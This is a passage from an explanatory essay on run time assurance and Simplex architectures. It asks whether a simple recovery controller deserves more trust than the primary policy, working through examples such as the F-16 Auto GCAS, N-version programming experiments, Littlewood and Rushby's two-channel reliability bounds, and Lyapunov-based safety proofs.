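# Whether a recovery policy can be trusted more than the policy it backs up

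## What is a recovery policy, and in what sense could it be trusted more?

A recovery policy is a controller that takes over when a system's usual controller is about to cause harm, and tries to bring the system back to a safe state. Aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and robots all use some version of one. Engineers call the overall arrangement run time assurance, or the Simplex architecture when control passes by a hard switch. They often call the recovery policy a backup, a fallback or a safety controller.

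The arrangement has three parts. The primary policy normally pursues the task. The switch monitors the system and determines when the primary policy must give up control. The recovery policy then acts until the danger is over. A "policy" here is a rule that maps each situation to an action, and a person, a page of code or a neural network can supply one.

Recovery policies are appealing because nobody has to prove the primary policy safe. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of an infusion pump on which a patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Engineers cannot verify the patient, but the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does. Researchers who want to use large learned models in vehicles and robots are now attracted to the same reasoning. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring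 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose monitoring a learned controller at runtime, with a verified safe controller ready to take over. However, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the safety guarantee holds only if the recovery policy and the switch both execute correctly in every control cycle.

### One takeover, step by step

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16s had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft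 came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

The primary policy in this case was a human. The state of the system is the set of quantities that affect what happens next, such as position, speed and bank angle. A dynamics model is a set of equations that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A violation is an event that the safety requirement forbids, which here is hitting the ground.

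Auto GCAS runs the dynamics model forward from the current state to predict the path the aircraft would fly if the recovery manoeuvre began now. It compares that path with stored terrain data plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the buffered terrain, however steep the dive. Once the path touches the buffered terrain, the switch gives control to the recovery policy, and the state at that moment is the takeover state. On the F-16, the recovery policy is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. It stays in control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

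That test depends on whether the pull-up would still work, not on how well the pilot is flying. The switch therefore relies on a forecast of the recovery policy's own performance, and if that forecast is too optimistic, the switch happens too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the same point about Simplex designs generally: the quality of the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can characterise the states the backup can handle.

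Those states are recoverable, meaning that a given recovery policy starting there would avoid all future violations. This is a stronger condition than being free of violations now. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

A little arithmetic makes the definition exact. Suppose that full braking takes one unit of speed off the car per unit of time. From speed *v* the car needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so at distance *d* from the wall the state is recoverable exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*d*. At distance 8, the highest recoverable speed is 4. Now swap in a recovery policy that brakes half as hard. The condition becomes *v*² ≤ *d*, and the highest recoverable speed falls to about 2.8. A car doing 3.5 at that distance is in a recoverable state under one policy and in a doomed one under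 the other. (At speed 5 no amount of braking helps.)

The computer checks the state only at intervals, so the switch also needs a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step and hand control to the recovery policy as soon as the state is outside the smaller set. The full recoverable set in that design is invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it while the recovery policy is in control.

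### Two things that "trusted more" can mean

Someone who calls the pull-up more trustworthy than the pilot may mean that it fails less often, or that there are better grounds for believing its stated failure rate, whatever that rate is. People easily confuse these two claims.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) separates uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and no amount of study will help. But if they don't know whether the coin is fair, they can gradually find out by tossing it many times. A recovery policy's failure probability is like the coin's bias, and tests, proofs and service records reduce the uncertainty about its value.

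A policy can have a low failure rate without good evidence for it. A learned recovery policy might in fact fail only once in a million takeovers, but engineers may have tried it only 100 times. Even if none of those trials failed, the results are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 3%, so nobody can yet justifiably call the policy excellent. There can also be strong evidence that a policy is unreliable. For example, if a crude recovery policy failed in 20,000 of 100,000 representative test takeovers, engineers can be confident that it fails about one time in five.

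Littlewood and Rushby also work with the probability that a component is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. This differs from a failure rate. A program with a known bug that causes a failure once in a billion runs is certainly imperfect but very reliable. Another program might have only a 1% chance of containing a bug, yet fail every time it matters if the bug exists. Littlewood and Rushby assume this pessimistic case in their calculations. When simplicity or a proof is offered as the reason for trust, it bears mainly on whether faults exist at all. Similarly, the standard description of Simplex as a verified backup behind an unverified primary controller is a claim about the evidence for each, and leaves open which fails more often.

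### The failure rate that counts

A recovery policy's failure rate also has to be its rate in takeover states. It acts only in those states, and they are far from a representative sample of ordinary operation.

Littlewood and Rushby consider pairs of safety systems in which either one can prevent the accident, and explain why the second is more likely to fail when the first has failed. Some situations are harder than others, and if the first system has just failed, the situation is more likely to be a hard one. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between a situation's difficulty for one system and its difficulty for the other. This covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both. If a switch waits until danger is near before handing over control, the second system faces even harder situations.

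Robot experiments show that a policy can do well from ordinary starting positions and much worse once a task has gone off course. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took simulated manipulation attempts that had gone wrong, replayed each one up to the point where it went off course, and let various policies continue from there. On one of the two platforms tested, the policy that did best from ordinary starting positions completed 98.83% of tasks from those positions but only 48.00% from the off-course states. The policy that did best from the off-course states completed 64.40% from there and 94.17% from ordinary starting positions. The experiment measured whether robots finished the task, not whether they avoided harm. The change in ranking is probably more informative than the percentages themselves, which depend on the decision to keep only scenarios from which a set of reference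 policies had recovered in 10% to 90% of trials.

Training can raise a policy's recovery rate while lowering its ordinary success rate. In exploratory results from *FailPoint-X* (2026), robot policies that learned from human takeovers got better at recovering, but the ordinary success rate of one of them fell from 43.9% before this training to 14.0% after it.

So how much does a recovery policy help? The following numbers are invented. Let the primary policy, left alone, cause a violation in 1 of every 1,000 missions. Let the switch miss 5% of these cases, and let the recovery policy fail in 20% of the takeovers it gets. Then

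P(system failure) = 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.00024.

In a million missions, the primary policy would have failed in 1,000. The switch misses 50 of them. The recovery policy takes over in the other 950 and fails in 190. The total is 240 violations instead of 1,000, about a fourfold reduction.

Suppose the same recovery policy fails only once in 10,000 ordinary missions that it flies from start to finish. Putting that figure into the formula in place of the 20% gives about 50 violations per million missions, a twentyfold gain. Forgetting the switch and multiplying the two policies' ordinary failure rates gives one violation in ten million missions. Both estimates are badly wrong because they rely on the recovery policy's excellent record on ordinary missions.

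The 5% and the 20% also depend on the other parts of the system. A switch that fires earlier hands over easier states, so the recovery policy fails less often. A new primary policy gets into trouble in new ways, which can change both figures even if the switch and the recovery policy stay the same. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) explains that, when an automatic judge decides whether a robot has succeeded, missed failures per run equal the frequency of failure times the share of failures the judge misses, and that this share can rise even if the judge stays the same. In the invented example, engineers might retrain the primary policy until it fails half as often. If the remaining failures are harder to spot and the switch misses 10% of them, there are still 50 missed cases per million.

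### When the switch fires without need

The calculation so far leaves out missions that would have gone well if the switch had not triggered. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a succession of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace the blackout to a monitor whose designers had assumed that roll rates above 40 degrees per second were physically implausible and must mean a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the bus as specified, which blanked the displays.

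An unneeded takeover adds a third term to the failure probability, namely the share of missions that would have been safe, times the chance that the switch fires anyway, times the chance that the takeover then causes a violation. Put both chances at 1%, again as invented numbers, and a million missions look like this:

| Case | Missions | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Primary policy would fail, switch misses it | 50 | 50 |
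| Primary policy would fail, recovery policy takes over | 950 | 190 |
| Primary policy would succeed, recovery policy takes over anyway | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Primary policy would succeed, switch stays quiet | 989,010 | 0 |

The total is now about 340, and the gain is only threefold. If the switch fires in 10% of the safe missions, unneeded takeovers alone cause about 1,000 violations, and the operator would do better with no recovery policy.

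The recovery policy's good ordinary record helps here, since an unneeded takeover usually begins in a harmless state. At one failure in 10,000, the 9,990 unneeded takeovers would lead to about one failed mission. But the handover itself can be dangerous. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, when even a flawlessly flown pull-up could be a disaster.

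*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) gives a formula for how a recovery mechanism changes the success rate of robots that retry failed tasks. Let *S* and *F* be the shares of runs that succeed and fail without the mechanism. If it rescues a fraction *c* of the failures and spoils a fraction *b* of the successes, the success rate changes by *cF* − *bS*. For one policy on one set of short tasks, successes outnumbered failures 124 to 1, so spoiling just 1% of the successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. In the invented example, *c* is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and the mechanism raises the success rate only if it spoils fewer than about one safe mission in 1,300. This limit falls as the primary policy improves.

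Violations also differ in severity, and Littlewood and Rushby weight each kind accordingly before adding them up. The engineers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the system, which then couldn't prevent any collisions.

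## Why might a simple recovery policy deserve more confidence?

Sha argued for simple backups in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides of the same title list the argument's three premises. The first is that more complex software is harder to make reliable. The second is that the last bugs are much harder to find than the first ones, so each further hour of work improves reliability less than the hour before. The third is that budgets are finite, so a team that builds two versions of something has less to spend on each.

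Sha then picked a simple formula that fits the first two premises:

R = exp(−*kCt*/*E*).

Here *R* is the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the development effort, and *k* is a scaling constant. The formula is an assumption, so it is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how often a real program will fail.

Suppose *kt* = 1 and a team has 10 units of effort (both numbers are invented). If the team writes a single version with complexity 1, its reliability is exp(−0.1) = 0.905. If the team instead writes three versions and takes a majority vote, the system works whenever at least two of them do. Each version then gets a third of the effort, so its reliability *r* drops to 0.741, and the system's reliability is 3*r*² − 2*r*³ = 0.833, which is lower than the single version's.

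Suppose the team now spends 8 units on the full version and 2 on a backup that is a tenth as complex. The full version's reliability falls to 0.882, but the backup reaches 0.951 on a quarter of the effort. If either one is enough to save the mission, the system fails only when both fail. That happens with probability 0.118 × 0.049, so the system's reliability is 0.994.

This figure assumes that the two failures are independent and that a perfect switch always picks the working version. Much of the gain comes from the switch, since two versions of full complexity with 5 units of effort each would reach 0.967 with the same switch. The three voting versions had no switch to identify which of them was wrong. Foo notes that Sha himself considered the assumptions hard to meet in practice. If the switch misses 5% of the full version's failures, the chance of system failure roughly doubles, from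 0.6% to 1.1%. If the backup fails only on missions where the full version has also failed, which is the worst possible kind of dependence, the chance is 4.9%, still about half the single version's 9.5%.

### What makes a backup simple

A backup can be simple because it only has to meet the critical requirements. The University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, give power steering as an example. Drivers like light steering, but they must be able to steer even when the power fails, and a mechanical backup is enough for that.

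Sha uses sorting to show how the parts fit together. The critical requirement is that a list comes out in the right order, and speed is desirable but not critical. Suppose a team can prove that bubble sort, a slow program, is correct, but can't verify a faster and more complicated program. The fast program runs first. A small verified program then checks that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list, and a timer detects whether the fast program has stalled. If the output is out of order or the timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted whatever the fast program does.

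Sha measures complexity by the number of states somebody has to check, and "residual" complexity by how much of that checking remains. A large program can count as simple in terms of residual complexity if somebody has already verified it and the new system uses it unchanged.

Sha describes the secondary of the Boeing 777's two flight controllers as simple. It derives from the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by his account had been in use for over 25 years. Boeing developed the normal controller specifically for the 777, to optimise flight over a wide range of conditions. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

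The 747 control laws' twenty-five years of service are good evidence, but they come from a different aircraft, and a controller "based on" those laws may have changed them. Most of the flying hours were presumably ordinary flight, whereas a secondary controller has to work after something has gone wrong. The service record is therefore better evidence that engineers understand the laws than of how often the controller would fail after taking over.

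### Why separately written programs fail together

Sha's comparison counts against voting partly because the versions share one budget. With 10 units of effort each, three versions would have reached a reliability of 0.975. Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote is called N-version programming, and its cost long limited it to a few safety-critical systems. Large language models have made programs cheap to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The lower cost weakens Sha's third premise but does not make the versions' failures independent.

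Extra versions can also reduce reliability over long missions. In an exercise in a later edition of the University of Illinois slides, students compare designs built from a component with a mean time to failure of ten years. After 15 years, a single component has a 22% chance of still working. Three of them in a majority vote have a 13% chance, because by then each one is more likely to have failed than not. One component plus a backup a tenth as complex has an 89% chance, if the backup received as much effort as the component. These figures again assume that failures are independent.

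Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

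Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs in their data shows how this could affect a backup. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 of the million cases. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936, so it was more than 99.9% reliable. But those 936 included all 323 cases on which program 8 failed. Program 20 would therefore have been worthless as a backup for program 8, and nobody could have known this from its ordinary failure rate.

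That pair is extreme. In about 92% of the cases where any program failed, only one did, so a second program would usually have helped.

Some of the shared failures came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but limited numerical precision can make the results differ in borderline cases. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle at one of them, but forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees qualify. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake.

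The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several faults that other programs shared. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had involved. Littlewood and Rushby cite favourable evidence from Airbus flight control systems, whose diverse software had been in service for a very long time with apparently no critical failures. The dispute is therefore more about how much diversity helps than whether it does, and multiplying failure rates assumes a particular answer.

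Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call this the input's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

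P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the value we would get under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 10% of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the other inputs. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but here they both fail on one in 10,000. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing too.

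The error from assuming independence grows with the number of versions. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a case with a spread of difficulty they considered reasonable, where the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions that voted cut the failure probability by a factor of about 100. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 100,000.

A simple recovery policy has an advantage over program 20 because it solves a different and easier problem than the primary policy does. Situations that are hard for one need not be hard for the other, though some will be. An icy road, for example, is difficult for any policy that drives a car.

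Testing also can't easily show whether two policies fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 demands and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in ten billion demands, and nobody can run enough trials to check that. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption when reliability is very high.

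### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use a simple backup without assuming that failures are independent. They consider two channels, A and B, either of which can bring a system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will fail on some "demands", the occasions when the system has to act. Channel B is so simple that it might be perfect, meaning it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it stayed in use.

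Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. There are four possible cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds on this demand | Safe | Safe |
| A fails on this demand | Safe | Assume that the system fails |

The bottom right-hand cell uses Littlewood and Rushby's pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. So

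P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB
= pA × pB.

The last step works because whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore does not change the probability that A gets the present demand wrong. Learning that B has failed on this demand would raise that probability, because it would suggest that the demand is hard.

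A finished program either has a fault or doesn't, so it seems odd to give a probability to B's imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of B as a random draw from all the programs that the same problem and development process might have produced. A pB of 0.01 then means that one in a hundred of those programs would be imperfect.

The result avoids the main difficulty with takeover states. Engineers no longer need to know how often the backup fails in the hard situations where the primary system fails, because a perfect backup doesn't fail in those either. The drawback is that an imperfect backup gets no credit, even one that is 99.9% reliable, like Program 20.

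Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, prompted this analysis. Either of the reactor's two protection systems can shut it down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Its designers had to show that it would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that a later study found one in 1,000 would still be tolerable, and that the regulator accepted that figure. Nobody could plausibly have called so much code fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and does not depend on software, and Littlewood and Rushby think its simplicity might have supported a claim of perfection. If assessors had put the chance of a design fault in it at 1%, the bound on both systems failing would have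 been 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The 1% is hard to justify. Assessors can raise their confidence in B with tests, analysis of the design and formal proof, though formal proof has limits. A single failure or fault found during this final assessment invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say that B must then be replaced entirely. They consider values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. By contrast, test engineers can estimate pA by running A on thousands of representative demands, at least down to about one failure in 10,000.

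Simplicity helps lower pB because there is less to check and there are fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed. Simplicity alone does not make pB small, since even a ten-line program can contain a mistake.

### How dependence returns through the assessors

The bound pA × pB holds for the true values of pA and pB, which nobody knows. Assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked even though the events are independent. If A fails during testing, assessors may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements. If the same requirements guided the design of B, they should trust B less too.

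Suppose, for example, that assessors see a 10% chance that the requirements are wrong. If the requirements are right, pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01. If they are wrong, pA is 0.1 and pB is 0.5. On average, pA is about 0.011 and pB about 0.059, and multiplying these averages gives about 0.0006. The correct method is to multiply the two values within each case and then average the results. This gives about 0.005, roughly eight times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the requirements are wrong.

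Littlewood and Rushby argue that only concerns common to both channels can link the beliefs in this way. Evidence that some demands are hard for A is no reason to doubt that B is perfect. They therefore put all the common concerns into one number, C, which here has nothing to do with Sha's complexity. It is the probability of a problem that makes both channels useless. If PA and PB are the assessors' average values for pA and pB when no such problem exists, the bound becomes

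C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

If C = 0.00001, PA = 0.001 and PB = 0.01, values they consider plausible and conservative, the system fails on about 2 demands in 100,000. C accounts for half of these failures. Making the backup simpler or checking it more carefully can remove most of the other half, but cannot bring the failure rate below C.

They also describe a method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that doesn't need C. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is. They may then multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts, 5% and 10%. This lets them be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, however their beliefs about pA and pB are related. The method gives a confidence level instead of an overall failure probability, and 15% is a lot of doubt for a nuclear reactor.

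### Backups that act when nobody needs them

A backup channel that responds perfectly to every real demand to shut down a reactor can still shut it down needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give the backup, B, a second probability of imperfection, for faults that cause these uncommanded activations. The rate of uncommanded activations due to B is at most that probability times the rate at which B would activate needlessly if it had such a fault.

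This product doesn't include the rate of real demands, so when real demands are rare, needless activations can far outnumber missed demands. Suppose a real demand arises once a year. With the failure probability of 2 in 100,000, the system misses one about every 50,000 years. Now suppose B has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it activate needlessly once a year. Assessors should then expect 0.01 needless activations per year, or one per century, which is 500 times the rate of missed demands.

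At a power station this may be acceptable, since an unneeded shutdown is expensive but leaves the reactor safe. Littlewood and Rushby also analyse aircraft designs in which a simple monitor watches a complex system and triggers a wider recovery when it detects a problem. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect already reduces the risk from missed failures considerably. They suggest that this chance may have to be as low as 1 in a million to address the risk from false alarms, unless a false alarm does little harm or tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise one.

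A perfect monitor can also check for the wrong condition, as the one on Flight 903 did. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for judging how well a monitored quantity indicates the event it stands for. It does so well in some situations and poorly in others, so it has a failure rate. This brings back the problem of hard cases, which the argument about B had avoided. The same applies to a switch that uses a forecast to decide when a recovery policy should take over. Even if engineers can verify the switch's code completely, they still have to ask how often the forecast is wrong.

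### When the primary policy can do damage first

In Littlewood and Rushby's table, the outcome is safe if the primary system, A, fails and the backup, B, is perfect. This is easy to accept for a reactor but hard to accept for a vehicle. If Sizewell B's primary protection system misses a demand, it doesn't shut the reactor down, but the secondary system can still do so. A car's primary policy is steering when it fails, so by the time the recovery policy takes over, the car may be in a state from which no policy could avoid a crash.

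The bound therefore needs another term. Let *u* be the probability that, on a given mission, the primary policy brings the system to a state outside the recovery policy's recoverable set before the switch acts. Then

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB + *u*.

If pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, as before, and 5% of the primary policy's failures end in a state from which even a perfect recovery policy could not recover, then the first term of the bound is 1 in 100,000 and *u* is 5 in 100,000. Proving the recovery policy perfect would lower the bound only from 6 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000.

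Engineers have to define a perfect recovery policy as one that succeeds from every state in the recoverable set, and show separately that every takeover begins inside that set. A stricter definition that required success from every state would not be a useful way to account for *u*, because no policy for a car would meet it. Then pB would be 1, and the bound would be no better than having no backup. Unlike pB, the probability *u* depends on the primary policy and the switch, so engineers have to estimate it again for each new version of either.

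Littlewood and Rushby say their two-channel design best suits systems that have a safe state, and they leave recovery mechanisms to future work.

Sha's sorting program avoids the problem because the fast program can rearrange the items in the list but cannot change, add or delete any. However badly the fast program fails, bubble sort still has all the original items to work with. Sha asks that control systems similarly prevent faults in the complex software from corrupting the simple component. Engineers can separate the two policies' memory, but both policies still drive the same car on the same road.

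His remedy is to check each command before carrying it out. In most control systems nobody can tell whether a command is correct, but it may be possible to tell whether the resulting state is one the simple controller can stabilise. The control system rejects any command that might lead outside those states and accepts all others. If its predictions were always right, and the physical system could not drift out of those states in any other way, *u* would be zero. The case for the simple policy therefore depends on predicting how the physical system will behave, and simplifying the policy's code does not make that prediction accurate.

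Simplicity can also affect *u* directly. As with the car approaching a wall, a recovery policy that gives up some braking power for simplicity can recover from fewer states. The switch must then act sooner, causing more unneeded takeovers, or the policy will face more states it can't handle. This trade-off isn't inevitable. Foo reports that the simple controllers in Sha's designs sacrifice performance to enlarge the set of states they can stabilise, and that this set is generally larger than the complex controller's. A controller that can recover from many more states is a better backup, even if it performs less well.

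## What does a formal proof about a simple recovery policy establish?

A short proof by induction shows what Sha's check on each command achieves. It has three premises:

- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- Before each action by the primary policy, the switch predicts the next state and allows the action only if that state is recoverable too.
- If the switch refuses the action, the recovery policy acts instead.

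Suppose the system is in a recoverable state. The switch allows the primary policy's action only if the next state is also recoverable. If the switch blocks the action, the recovery policy acts instead. Because the recovery policy would avoid every violation from the current state onwards, it would also do so from the next state, so that state is recoverable too. Either way, the system is still in a recoverable state one step later, and the same reasoning applies to each step after that. No recoverable state is itself a violation, so no violation ever happens.

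Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proves a version of this result without assuming anything about the primary policy. Both cases of the argument end in a recoverable state whatever that policy does, so it can be a neural network, a human driver or a random number generator, and engineers can replace it without redoing the proof.

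The proof's guarantee fails if the switch allows an action that leads to an unrecoverable state. Blocking a harmless action only reduces performance, because the recovery policy can still take over from the current state. The switch can therefore treat every doubtful state as unrecoverable. Bastani even lets it block an action whenever its calculation runs out of time.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and its recovery policy brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs *v*²/12 metres to stop from speed *v*, which is 33.3 m at 20 m/s.

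A switch that waited until the wall was 33.3 m away would often be too late. Suppose it checks the car every 0.1 s, and the primary policy can accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks. In that time the car travels 2.0 m and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs another 34.3 m to stop. The switch must therefore require about 36.4 m before it lets the primary policy accelerate. At other speeds the required distance is

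0.1*v* + 0.015 + (*v* + 0.3)²/12.

If the switch has access to the command the primary policy has proposed, it can require less distance for milder commands. For example, coasting for 0.1 s at 20 m/s requires only 35.3 m.

Now let the primary policy be as bad as possible, so that it always accelerates towards the wall, starting 40 m away:

| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance required to allow acceleration | In control for the next 0.1 s |
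|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 40.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 36.4 m | Primary policy |
| 0.1 s | 38.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 37.4 m | Primary policy |
| 0.2 s | 35.9 m | 20.6 m/s | 38.5 m | Recovery policy |

At the takeover the car needs 35.4 m to stop and has 35.9 m, so full braking would stop it a little over half a metre from the wall.

The proof rules out a collision, but it doesn't guarantee smooth driving. Once the speed drops below about 3.7 m/s, that spare half metre is enough for another 0.1 s of acceleration, so the switch returns control to the primary policy. The car then approaches the wall in a series of jerks. Designers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for the primary policy to regain control than to keep it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, for example, a robot's primary policy regains control only once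 the robot is in a small region around its intended path.

### Lyapunov functions

A single formula describes all the recoverable states of the braking car, but most systems have no such formula. The induction also works with a smaller set of recoverable states, provided that the set contains no violations and the recovery policy always keeps the system inside it, so engineers don't have to find every recoverable state.

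One way to find such a set is to use a linear controller, whose command is a fixed multiple of how far each state variable is from its target. For example, a balancing robot's tilt might grow by 20% per time step if nothing corrects it (the numbers are invented). The controller removes 0.7 degrees for every degree of tilt, so a tilt of *x* becomes 1.2*x* − 0.7*x* = 0.5*x*. If *V* = *x*², each step cuts *V* to a quarter of its previous value. If *V* is at most 4 now, it will never exceed 4, so the tilts between −2 and 2 degrees form an invariant set.

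*V* is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step while the controller acts. The energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl behaves similarly. The controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it eventually reaches the target, and a Lyapunov function identifies part of that region.

A proof can cover far fewer states than the recovery policy can recover from. Suppose a tilt of more than 3 degrees counts as a violation, and the motor can remove at most 1.4 degrees per step. Above 2 degrees, the controller's command exceeds what the motor can deliver, so the tilt no longer halves at each step and the proof doesn't apply. But a robot tilted by 3 degrees would still recover with the motor at full power, going to 2.2 degrees and then to 1.24. A switch that relies on the proof would hand control to the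 recovery policy earlier than necessary.

With several state variables, engineers usually try *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* is now the list of deviations from the target and *P* is a matrix. The states with *V* ≤ *c* then form an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The proof must show that *V* falls at every step from every state in the ellipse, that the ellipse contains no violations, and that the controller never commands more than the actuators can deliver. Bastani notes that for safety alone, *V* doesn't have to fall as long as it never rises inside the region, since the system doesn't need to reach the target.

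Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, have a computer choose the controller and the ellipse together. Their main condition is

(*A* − *BK*)ᵀ*P*(*A* − *BK*) ≤ (1 − *α*)*P*.

Here *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* describes the effect of a command, and *K* contains the controller's multipliers. The condition means that *V* shrinks by at least a fraction *α* at each step. The computer searches for the largest ellipse that fits within the safety limits. The barrier function *V* − *c* is negative inside the ellipse, zero on its edge and positive outside. Since *V* never rises, a system that starts inside the ellipse cannot leave it.

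They also want recovery to finish by a deadline, which determines *α*. For example, if the controller has 50 steps to bring the system four times closer to its target, *V* has to fall to a sixteenth of its starting value, because it grows with the square of the distance. This requires *V* to fall by 5.4% per step. The conversion is exact only if the ellipse is a circle. In a stretched ellipse, the system can move away from the target while *V* falls, so *V* may have to fall faster than their formula gives to guarantee the deadline. Their optimisation problem also doesn't limit the size of the commands, so someone would have to check separately that the actuators can deliver them.

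Adhikary and Dey tested the method on simulations of an aircraft's pitch and of an inverted pendulum, each with four state variables. Finding a controller took about 0.43 seconds on an ordinary computer, and every simulated trajectory they plotted recovered. Tighter deadlines left fewer usable controllers. For the pendulum, they found controllers that could recover within 2.5 seconds at eight different update rates, but within 2 seconds at only three. With a 1-second deadline, the safe regions were too small to be useful.

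This calculation grows moderately with the number of state variables. *P* has 10 independent entries for four variables and 78 for twelve. But the method requires linear dynamics, so Adhikary and Dey replace the real equations with a linear approximation around one operating point.

Bastani uses sum-of-squares programming for dynamics described by polynomials. To prove that an expression is never negative, a computer tries to write it as a sum of squared polynomials. The computation grows quickly with the number of variables, because a general polynomial of degree six has 210 coefficients in four variables and 18,564 in twelve.

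Ellipses also cover less of the state space as the number of variables grows. If the safety requirement sets upper and lower limits on each variable, the allowed states form a box. The largest ellipse that fits in the box covers 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four, and 0.03% in twelve. Some of the uncovered states will be unrecoverable anyway, but the proof doesn't show which.

### Reachability analysis

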